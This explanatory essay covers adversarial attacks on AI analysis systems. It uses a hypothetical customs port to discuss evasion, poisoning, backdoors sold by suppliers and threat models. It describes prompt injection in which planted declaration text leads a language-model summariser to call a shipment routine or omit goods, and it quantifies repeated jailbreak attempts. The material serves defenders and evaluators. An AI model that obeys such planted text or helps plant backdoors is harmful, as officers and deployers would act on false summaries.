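# Deliberate attacks on AI analysis systems, and why deployers should plan for them

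## What does it mean to attack an AI analysis system?

An AI analysis system uses a trained model to turn evidence (images, files, text, records) into a label, score or summary that informs a decision. Banks use such systems to flag suspicious payments, insurers to sort claims, and security firms to recognise malicious files. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for the decisions it makes with the output. An attack is a deliberate effort to make the output wrong in a way that benefits the attacker. The attacker does not need to break into a computer, because the person being analysed usually supplies some of the evidence. For example, fraudsters write their own insurance claims and spammers write their own emails. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

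At a hypothetical port, customs officers can open 100 of the 5,000 containers that arrive each day, and they use AI to choose which. The system ranks every container by risk, using an X-ray image, the importer's cargo declaration, and the importer's trading history. To avoid inspection, a smuggler's risk score only has to be low enough to keep the container out of the top 100.

### From evidence to decision

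A container of ceramic tiles might have forty kilograms of cocaine hidden in the middle. At the collection stage, a lorry pulls it through a scanner, which records an X-ray image. At the processing stage, software crops the image, evens out the contrast, shrinks it to a standard size and passes it to the model as a grid of numbers. The model computes a score, say 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system combines this score with figures from the declaration and the trading history, and its output ranks the container 1,840th on the day's list. At the human decision stage, an officer sends the first hundred containers to the inspection bay. This one leaves by the main gate, and nothing on the officer's screen shows that anything has gone wrong.

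The part that scores the X-ray is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "suspicious" and "ordinary". Most classifiers contain a function, often written g(x), that turns an input x into a number, and a threshold that turns the number into a class. Developers use an algorithm to choose this function instead of writing it by hand. In supervised learning, as *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes it, they train the model by collecting past examples with the right answers attached and having the algorithm pick, from a large family of functions, the one with the least error on those examples. For the customs service, the examples are old X-ray images, and the answers are what officers found when they opened the containers. After training, the model scores containers whose contents nobody has checked. It can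 miss a real case (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). The service retrains the model from time to time on the latest inspections, so its use also affects later training.

A language model handles the declaration. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. The customs service gives the model an instruction ("list anything here that does not fit the importer's usual trade") followed by the declaration, and the model produces a short summary for the officer. The declaration comes from the importer, but it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the service's instruction.

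### Accident and attack

All of this rests on an assumption that engineers call stationarity: the data a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as the data it learned from (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*). This is close enough to true for many tasks. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, names translation and Go as cases where the assumption holds, and intrusion detection as one where it fails, because attackers will look for inputs that the training data did not cover. An ordinary classifier cannot decline such inputs. Papernot imagines an insurer's model with three categories: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If the model receives the records of a patient who is merely short-sighted, it must still choose one of the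 three.

AI analysis systems also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. A worn detector in a scanner may cause the customs service to miss two extra loads in a hundred, and which smugglers benefit is a matter of luck. But a smuggler who discovers that the model overlooks packages behind frozen fish will hide every later load there. The error rate the service measured last year may have been accurate, but it is now of little help because the smuggler is deliberately exploiting one of the model's errors.

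The best-known version of this contrast comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. It compares "Murphy's" computer, which fails through bugs and bad luck, with a computer under an opponent's control, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In one of the paper's cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight, while the mainframe was busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief with a card-encoding machine did not have to break the encryption. He put another person's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN.

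Chance would almost never produce that failure. A card's data would have to be corrupted into a second valid account number while the card was held by someone ready to use it. The thief could produce the failure whenever he liked, and he taught others how to do it. After at least two criminal trials, the bank moved to fully online checking. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, includes repetition in the definition, describing an adversary who tries to make things fail in the worst way, at the worst time, "again and again".

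An attacker also responds to repairs. If the customs service retrains its model and the frozen fish stop working, the smuggler tries scrap metal. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that this differs in kind from the drift that many learning systems already handle. Those systems treat change as independent of the classifier, like a new fashion in imports, whereas an adversary changes the data in response to the classifier.

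An officer cannot tell from a single missed container whether the cause was bad luck or a smuggler's experiment. An attack is also distinct from the offence the system is meant to detect. Barreno and colleagues, writing about software that watches a network for break-ins, reserve "attack" for acts against the learning system and call the break-ins "intrusions". By the same rule, smuggling is the offence the customs service is looking for, and the attack is whatever the smuggler does to change the score. An attack does not have to be a crime. Dalvi and colleagues' list of adversaries includes webmasters who rework their pages to climb in search results, and merchants who keep changing their sites so that price-comparison software cannot read them.

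### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that the model misjudges it. For example, a smuggler might pack cocaine among goods of similar density because the X-ray model gives such loads low scores.

Poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or consults, so that its later outputs are wrong. For example, a smuggler might bribe an inspector to record "nothing found" for containers that hold contraband. The next version of the screening model, trained on those records, would learn to treat similar containers as safe.

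Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. For example, an attacker might add a line to the goods description telling the reader to report the shipment as routine. The attempt succeeds if the model follows that instruction in its summary.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues called attacks on training "causative" and attacks that do not affect training "exploratory". These categories roughly match poisoning and evasion. Their scheme has no counterpart to prompt injection because the classifiers of the time did not take instructions.

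### From ciphers to neural networks

Cryptographers assumed a capable opponent long before machine learning existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, required a cipher to remain secure even if the enemy learned its design. Only the key had to stay secret, and correspondents could change it at will. The mathematician Claude Shannon, whose *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave cryptography a general mathematical theory, shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

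The principle is awkward to apply to a trained model because a model has no obvious equivalent of the key. Replacing a model means retraining it, which is slow and expensive, and the new model may well repeat many of the old one's mistakes. Papernot still applies the principle to machine learning, arguing that keeping the design secret offers little protection because an insider can leak the model and anyone who owns a device containing it may be able to extract it.

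Spammers brought the problem into machine learning through real attacks rather than laboratory experiments. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how they first misspelled the words that filters counted against them and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the whole text inside an attached image. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and the spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

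Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a formal game, with costs and rewards for each side. Their filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. It gives every word a weight, the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and calls a message spam if the sum of its weights passes a threshold. The spammer then looks for the lowest-cost changes that bring the total down to the threshold. If a message is six points over and each well-chosen word lowers its total by half a point, adding twelve such words is enough.

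The test used 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. Without tampering, the filter missed 94 spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. False positives stayed at two throughout, so a manager who tracked only complaints about lost mail would not have noticed the attack.

A second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues designed to expect these additions, missed 93. This large improvement owed much to the set-up, in which each side knew the other's costs and the filter knew the spammer's strategy. Over repeated rounds, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Words that worked in one round became suspicious in the next, fell out of use, and then worked again. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that no real spammer has perfect knowledge of a filter, and gave efficient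 methods for learning enough about one to attack it.

Barreno and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could slip a particular item past a learning system, and whether an attacker could make the system so unreliable that its administrators would switch it off. In 2008, part of the same Berkeley group showed that the second kind of attack was feasible. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by sending it emails that contained a dictionary's worth of ordinary words. The filter learned from these emails as examples of spam, so ordinary words began to count against legitimate mail. With about 10,000 messages in the training set, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter useless to most people. Nelson and colleagues admit that the emails were enormous. Twice that number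 contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. A length check might have caught them, though a spammer could have adapted.

Up to this point most evasion work concerned simple filters that add up weights. In research that they first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, gave a method for any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, including neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple arithmetic units. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and computes the gradient of the score, which shows how small changes to the file's measured features would lower g(x) fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way, computes the gradient again, and continues without going further than a fixed distance from the original. In symbols, the attacker looks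 for the x that

minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures the effort or cost of the changes. Biggio and colleagues used the method on detectors of malicious PDF files and found them easy to evade. PDFs impose a further restriction, since an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from the file and has to work by adding it. Smugglers face limits of the same sort. They can repack the cargo, but they cannot edit the customs service's scan.

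At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published the result that made the subject famous. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a tiny, carefully computed change to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Deep neural networks, which are models with many layers, were setting records in image recognition at the time. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first.

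Biggio and Roli trace the field to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and call it a misconception to date it from this discovery, as many later papers do. They also mention earlier work in which researchers deceived fingerprint readers with fingers made of plastic-like material. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) notes that the gradient attack on PDF detectors also came before adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues added evidence that the best image models of the day had the weakness too, and that the necessary change could be too small to see. They also used handwritten digits to compare accidental damage with attack. The network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It classified none correctly when the digits had been altered by computation, although they remained easy to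 read.

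## What does an attacker want, know and control?

What an attack can achieve depends on the attacker as well as the model. Szegedy and colleagues had access to the network and could alter any pixel, but a smuggler at the port has neither advantage. Security engineers therefore start by writing a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change.

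*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for attacks. It sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle attacked, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A draft successor released in November (NIST, 2026) keeps these dimensions and adds an index of attacks on agentic systems, in which models act through software tools.

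Predictive systems produce labels and scores, and generative systems produce text, images or other content. The port's X-ray classifier is predictive, and the language model that summarises declarations is generative. The two main stages are training, when poisoning happens, and deployment, when evasion and prompt injection happen. With generative systems, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, so the customs service may have had no contact with the people who trained its summariser.

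### Four goals

In an attack on availability, the attacker tries to stop other people from getting timely, reliable use of the system. In an attack on integrity, the attacker makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker's purpose instead of the deployer's, as when a smuggler lowers his own risk score. In an attack on privacy, the attacker extracts information that the deployer meant to keep secret, such as training records or details of the model itself. Attackers often steal a model to prepare for something else. For example, a smuggler with a working copy can test loads on it at home.

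Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, for generative systems only. The attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. For example, a customs officer misuses the summariser if he gets it to write a fraudulent email. He is the system's user and gets the output he asked for, while the harm falls on somebody else. By contrast, when a smuggler hides an instruction in a declaration, the officer is the victim and probably never learns of the attack.

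Wording that defeats a model's restrictions in a direct conversation can also work inside a document, but fewer of the remedies carry over. A deployer can log its users' requests, check their identities and close their accounts. It can do little of that to importers, who have no accounts on the summariser and have to file declarations anyway. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also helps little, because a false summary such as "Routine shipment of ceramic tiles" contains nothing that looks dangerous. A supplier's evidence that users cannot coax its model into dangerous answers therefore does not show whether importers can make it write false summaries, which is the customs service's main concern.

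### What the attack does to the decision

NIST defines attackers' goals in terms of a system's properties, but the head of inspections at the port would sort attacks by their effect on the list of containers.

An attacker's simplest goal is to hide a real case. If the smuggler's container would rank 60th without interference, he needs to push it down at least 41 places to get it out of the top 100.

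He can get the same result without changing his own score, by raising other people's. He only needs to make forty-one harmless containers look worse than his. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists "wrong prediction flooding" as a separate threat, with the example of a network monitor that raises many false alarms. At the port, a flood uses up a fixed number of inspections. In an office that must review every alert above a threshold, it creates a backlog. Flooding is expensive with shipping containers but very cheap with emails.

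An attacker can also manipulate a summary. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which text planted in a source made a language model summarise it wrongly, repeat information the attacker chose, or leave out particular sources. Omission is probably the hardest of these to catch, because every sentence in the summary may still be true. For example, a toy importer might declare industrial solvents, and the summary the officer reads might leave them out.

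Some attacks stop the analysis. A short planted instruction can make a language model do a long, pointless task before it answers, or start each sentence with the end-of-text marker, so that the officer gets a blank response. Other attacks use inputs that take a classifier unusually long to process. The smuggler's gain depends on the port's rule for containers without a score. If the port lets them through to keep trade moving, stopping the analysis helps the smuggler as much as hiding the cocaine would. If the port holds them, the queue grows and managers come under pressure to relax the rule.

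The last effect is a loss of trust among staff. Suppose a gang sends ten containers of harmless goods, packed to look as suspicious as possible, and officers spend a week searching them in vain. The model is as accurate as before on everyone else's cargo, but officers may start to overrule it. NIST's taxonomy has no heading for this. It resembles an attack on availability, because people won't use a system they don't believe, but measuring uptime would not reveal it.

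### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the design of a neural network but not the numbers it learned. Testers make the strong assumption of white-box knowledge to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

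Bitton and colleagues use a finer scale, from perfect knowledge down to knowing only what task the system performs. They also separate knowledge from access. A smuggler may know that the port's model was trained on a public collection of X-ray images but be unable to change any of the images.

How much a black-box attacker learns from each attempt depends on what the system returns. If it returns a score, he can tell from a drop from 0.31 to 0.29 that his last change helped. With only a label, "suspicious" or "ordinary", he learns nothing until the label changes. The smuggler at the port learns even less, because he sees only whether officers opened his container, which also depends on the other 4,999 that arrived the same day.

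### What the attacker can touch

Many attackers can touch only the physical object. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, studied this position for software that looks for prohibited items in luggage. An X-ray beam of strength I₀ that passes through material of thickness x comes out with strength

I = I₀ · exp(−μx),

where μ depends on the density and atomic composition of the material. If one plate halves the beam, two plates cut it to a quarter. Colour and printed patterns, which attackers use against ordinary cameras, have almost no effect. Liu and colleagues therefore worked with shape. They used a detector of their own to compute the outline of a small metal object, made it on a 3D printer, and placed it in the bag without covering the prohibited item. The objects took up 1.78 per cent of the image. In the black-box version, the attacker designs the object on one model and uses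 it against another, and Liu and colleagues report a successful attack on a commercial inspection system.

They mostly counted any wrong label as a success. This overstates the attacker's success, since screeners would still open a bag if the software labeled a pistol as a knife. They also tried the harder task of making the software treat the item as background, which is the result a smuggler needs.

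An attacker has more exact control over a submitted file than over physical cargo. Cargo shifts at sea and lorries stop at slightly different angles, but a declaration reaches the summariser exactly as the importer typed it.

An attacker can add material to public sources by publishing it. Some training collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what the pages contain. If the port's summariser checks an importer's website to see what goods it usually trades, the smuggler can write what the website says.

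Suppliers handle the training data, the code and the finished model. Researchers have planted backdoors, which are hidden rules that respond to a chosen trigger, in models that other developers then adapted. Some of the backdoors survived the adaptation. Using a backdoor normally requires somebody to plant the rule and somebody to present the trigger.

An insider may be able to change inspection records, thresholds or the ranking itself. An insider can also sell what they know to a black-box attacker without changing anything, which makes the buyer a grey-box attacker.

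### A threat model for the port

The table applies these headings to three attackers. The sums of money are illustrative, like the port itself.

| | Casual smuggler | Organised group | Corrupt supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | One load through the gate | A route that works for years | Payment from smugglers, and no discovery |
| Knows | That the port scans containers and ranks them by software | The type of scanner, which of its own containers officers opened, and whatever a bribed officer reveals | Everything about the X-ray model, but not what is in any given container |
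| Can touch | The packing of one container and the wording of one declaration | Dozens of containers, several front companies with their trading histories and websites, and some inspection records | Training images, code and every update to the model |
| Can afford | $1,000 and one attempt | $1 million a year and the loss of some loads | Staff time, but not one failure that investigators can trace to it |
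| Likely attack | Dense goods around the package, a dull declaration, perhaps a line of planted text copied from the internet | Test shipments, a surrogate model, decoys, false inspection records | A backdoor, with the trigger for sale |

The casual smuggler cannot learn from experience, because he loses the load and possibly his freedom the first time he fails. He has to rely on guesswork and on tricks that other people have found.

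The organised group can pay for experiments. Suppose it ships fifty containers, at $5,000 each, with harmless packages of the same density as cocaine hidden behind frozen fish. If officers open none of them and the tests are independent, the group can be 95 per cent confident that the risk of inspection for this arrangement is below about 6 per cent. The experiment costs $250,000, a quarter of the group's yearly budget, and the estimate holds only until the customs service retrains the model. The group can also buy an importer with ten years of honest trade, which improves the third input to the ranking and requires no technical skill.

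The supplier is in the opposite position. It knows everything about the model but has no cargo to smuggle, so it becomes dangerous when it finds a customer. It could train the model to give a low score to any container with a certain arrangement of metal rods near the doors, then sell that information to one gang. The port's own tests probably wouldn't include that arrangement. If the port assessed the supplier and the gang separately in its threat model, it could rate both as manageable and miss the risk of the two working together.

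The page should also record what the port assumes these attackers cannot do, which in this version is edit a scan after the machine has recorded it. That assumption needs checking if the scanner sends its images over a network that a contractor maintains, although NIST leaves break-ins of that kind to ordinary cybersecurity. The port should also consider that a smuggler could bribe a guard to wave a lorry around the scanner. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a smuggler will compare the cost of the bribe with the cost of attacking the AI system.

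### When the threat model is too narrow

Much of the research on defending image classifiers has assumed an attacker quite unlike any of these three. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an image x, picked at random, with the correct label y. He may add a change δ, and he looks for the one that

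maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L measures the model's error, ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change across the pixels, and ε is a small limit. Many of the papers justified the limit by saying that people must not notice the change.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Most attackers can change their input far more freely. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers are on his side. A banned visitor trying to get past a face-recognition camera and a human guard can wear any disguise that passes for a real face. Spammers can write whatever they like as long as the advertisement survives, and smugglers can similarly pack any load that includes the cocaine. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera.

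The usual example in this research was a stop sign with small alterations that would make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking a sign over takes no expertise, works in any light and always prevents the car from seeing it. A car that can cope with a missing sign is also safer when wind blows one down.

The size limit is also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet for most images it counts as a large change. At the port, a supplier might truthfully report that its model withstands any change of up to 3 per cent in the brightness of each pixel. That result does not cover a smuggler who turns a pallet around, because doing so changes many pixels by much more than 3 per cent.

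Gilmer and colleagues tested how much protection a defence loses when the attacker no longer has to keep changes small. They took the best available defence for a standard set of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break this defence within the size limit. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change the background freely while staying clear of the pen strokes. The digits remained easy to read, but the defended model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. The median number of tries before an error was six.

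The little field evidence available supports the same conclusion. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample leans towards clumsy attacks, since a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. Still, these attackers made visible changes and got some benefit from them. The criticism also applies more to the size limit than to computed attacks in general. Liu and colleagues computed the shape of their metal objects, but used only objects that a traveller could put in a suitcase.

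Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made the model less accurate on ordinary images, and they disagreed about how much this matters for security. The paper's main argument treats it as a loss of security, because an attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, objected that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. A rare mistake that works every time is more useful to a smuggler than a common one he cannot predict. Goodfellow proposed estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. The customs service would need its own estimate before it accepted more errors on honest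 cargo in return for fewer on smugglers' cargo.

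## Why does a good test score say little about an attacked system?

Developers usually set aside some of their labelled examples before training a model, then count the trained model's errors on them. The customs service might keep back a tenth of its past inspections. The resulting score is often the main evidence a supplier can offer, and it may be accurate. But it only measures how well the model handles loads that smugglers packed before they were trying to evade it.

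### Ordinary and adversarial risk

Held-out data measure ordinary risk, which is the average error over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here x is an input, such as the scan and papers for one container, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution that inputs and labels come from, in this case the port's usual mix of cargo. The system f gives x the label f(x). The loss ℓ measures how bad a mistake is, and in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. E is the average over D, so with this loss R(f) is the share of containers that the system labels wrongly.

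Adversarial risk is the average of the worst error an attacker can reach. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define it along these lines:

R_adv(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in N(x) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

N(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker could present in place of x, including x itself. A container of cocaine now counts as an error if any packing in N(x) would get it through, whether or not a smuggler has thought of it yet. Uesato and colleagues define N(x) as a small region around x. A smuggler doesn't need to keep his changes small, so for the port N(x) should include every packing he can afford. An honest importer changes nothing, so his N(x) contains only x.

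Test examples are random draws from D, so the average error on them is an unbiased estimate of ordinary risk, neither too high nor too low on average. A larger test makes that estimate more precise, but it still does not estimate adversarial risk, because nobody has searched N(x) for the packing that works. A tester can attack the system to look for one, but a failed search may only mean that the tester searched badly. As Uesato and colleagues point out, any particular attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk. One defended image classifier in their study scored 75 per cent in its original evaluation and 0 per cent against their stronger attack.

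*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of adversarial risk. A useful refinement from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) excludes changes that alter the correct label. If a smuggler takes the cocaine out of his container, the system will label it "ordinary", but he has not beaten the system, because that label is now correct. The definition also excludes inputs that the system gets wrong without tampering, and treats them as ordinary errors.

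### A million containers

The port receives a million containers in 200 days, of which 1,000 hold contraband. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the system flags every container whose score passes a threshold, instead of ranking them. It misses 5 per cent of the containers with contraband and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Then 60 per cent of smugglers adopt a concealment method that works 80 per cent of the time.

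| | Before the concealment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband loads missed | 50 | 500 |
| Contraband loads found | 950 | 500 |
| Harmless containers flagged | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Accuracy | 97.997% | 97.952% |

Six hundred smugglers use the concealment, and 480 of them get through. The other 400 smuggle as before, and the system misses 20 of their loads. Missed loads have risen tenfold, but accuracy has fallen by less than a twentieth of a percentage point because 999 in every 1,000 containers are harmless. A system that never flagged anything would score 99.9 per cent, which is higher than either accuracy figure in the table.

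The service could avoid part of this problem by reporting the miss rate separately, since that rises from 5 to 50 per cent. But it would have to measure the rate on the new loads. On last year's held-out inspections the system still misses only 5 per cent, because nobody was using the concealment when those loads were packed. The 500 missed containers leave undetected, so managers see officers finding about half as much contraband as before and could easily conclude that smuggling has declined.

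The true miss rate of 50 per cent lies between the ordinary risk for contraband, which is 5 per cent, and the adversarial risk. The adversarial risk is at least 80 per cent if every smuggler can use the concealment and it works equally well for all of them, and higher if other methods work on some of the remaining loads. Even this risk looks harmless when honest cargo is included in the average, because 800 missed loads raise the error rate over the whole million from 2.003 per cent without an attack to only 2.078 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask for both the ordinary and the adversarial risk on contraband alone.

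Competing products can also rank differently on the two figures. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack, because the classifier that does best on untouched data may quickly lose its lead as attacks get stronger. Suppose a rival system misses 8 per cent of ordinary contraband loads but only 20 per cent of concealed ones. It does worse than the first system on the supplier's test, but becomes the better choice once about 5 per cent of smugglers have learned the concealment method.

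### Three hundred attempts

So far each smuggler has had one try. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that its system stops 99 per cent of attacks even if a patient attacker will probably get through.

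The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal when suppliers quote an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output it wanted. In tests of language models, many researchers count a goal as achieved if any of up to K attempts works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which covers attempts to get round a model's restrictions, points out that this gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed. Trying 90 times instead of once can raise the figure from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens comparing a best-of-392 result with a single-attempt result to a medical trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

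Cost also limits the number of attempts. A spammer can send 300 emails for almost nothing, but at $5,000 per test shipment, 300 attempts would cost the organised group $1.5 million, more than its annual budget.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true chance can be lower or higher than the formula gives. It is lower when attempts resemble one another, because a packing that failed once will probably fail again, and when some targets are much harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation between targets with a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose the average chance of success is 1 per cent but most targets are nearly immune (α = 0.1, β = 9.9). An attacker who needs a particular victim, here one chosen at random, has about a 29 per cent chance of at least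 one success in 300 attempts, while an attacker who will accept any victim and tries 300 different targets once each has about a 95 per cent chance.

Published success rates for prompt injection level off over repeated attempts in the same way. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100. For Opus 4.6, which replaced it, VentureBeat reports 17.8 per cent on one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth. The same attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment,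 so an attack success rate means little without a description of the task the model was doing.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts has a higher chance of success than the formula gives. Suppose a smuggler has 100 possible packings and exactly one gets through. Picking at random each time gives the smuggler a 63 per cent chance of success within 100 attempts, while never repeating a packing guarantees success by the hundredth. An attacker who can see a score after each attempt may need far fewer attempts.

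For the same reason, a long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts had been alike and independent, the chance of success per attempt would very probably be below 0.05 per cent. Willison accepts that developers have made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against using a system in which one success could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that testers report how varied their attempts were as well as how many they made.

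### The defender moves first

Neither kind of risk includes what the attacker stands to gain. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer disguises a message only if the cheapest disguise that works costs less than the delivered message is worth. The simulated spammer earned 20 units for each delivered message and paid one unit for each added word, which set the limit of 20 words. When he could only replace words with synonyms, at the same price, the ordinary filter missed 408 of the 481 spam messages instead of all of them.

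The order of moves also matters. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) model the contest as a game in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. The defender leads because the port has to install a model before smugglers can study it. Earlier work had both sides move at once and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own strategy alone. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a defender who relies on such an equilibrium may do very badly if the attacker can probe the model before preparing data.

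They also object to assuming that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. A fraudster wants money, so a defender who prepares for maximum harm may pay for unnecessary protection. The same objection applies to adversarial risk, which includes the worst packing in N(x) even if no smuggler would profit from it.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, extended the idea to people who are not criminals. Their two players are the Jury, which publishes a classifier f, and the Contestant, who may change his input x before the Jury classifies it. The classifier gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. The Contestant chooses

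Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to the person being classified, so he changes his input from x to Δ(x) only if the change costs less than 2. The Jury wants f(Δ(x)), its classification of the changed input, to match the correct label of the original x as often as possible.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that knows children do better if their parents own many books. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and the cost of books means a family will buy at most 39 to get in. If the school admits anyone with 101 books, a family with 62 can buy its way in. If it raises the bar to 140, families with more than 100 books will buy enough to qualify, and the rest will find it too expensive. The school then gets the families it wanted, but one with 110 books has to buy 30 more, which it may never read.

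The port could try the same thing by flagging any container that might be a suspicious one disguised by a smuggler. But honest importers don't know about the model and would not repack their goods to avoid being flagged, so many of their containers would go to the inspection bay, which can take only 100 a day.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave the simulated spammer a large penalty for removing a web link, which is often the whole purpose of the message, and a small penalty for adding words. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers made only small changes and the assumed penalties were partly wrong. Because Hardt and colleagues chose the penalties and simulated the spammers' responses, the result shows that rough estimates of the penalties can help, but not how real spammers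 would respond. For some simple kinds of penalty, they found an efficient way to get close to the best possible classifier. In general the problem is computationally intractable, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that either the defender or the attacker can end up as the leader, depending on how often each one updates. If the port retrained every week and a gang needed six months to set up a route, the port would in effect be replying to the gang. Papernot gives an example in which the second mover has the advantage, whichever side it is. A developer may plant a hidden response in its own model to recognise stolen copies, and a thief can then try to remove it. When an attacker plants a backdoor, the developer can try to remove it. In both cases, removal is often easier than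 planting something that lasts.

The leader can also commit to a rule that includes chance. Dritsoula and colleagues (2017) note that in many security games the equilibrium requires players to choose at random between several actions. If the port opens one container in 100 at random, regardless of score, a smuggler who knows everything about the model still faces a 1 per cent risk that a given container will be opened.

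### One weakness, many ports

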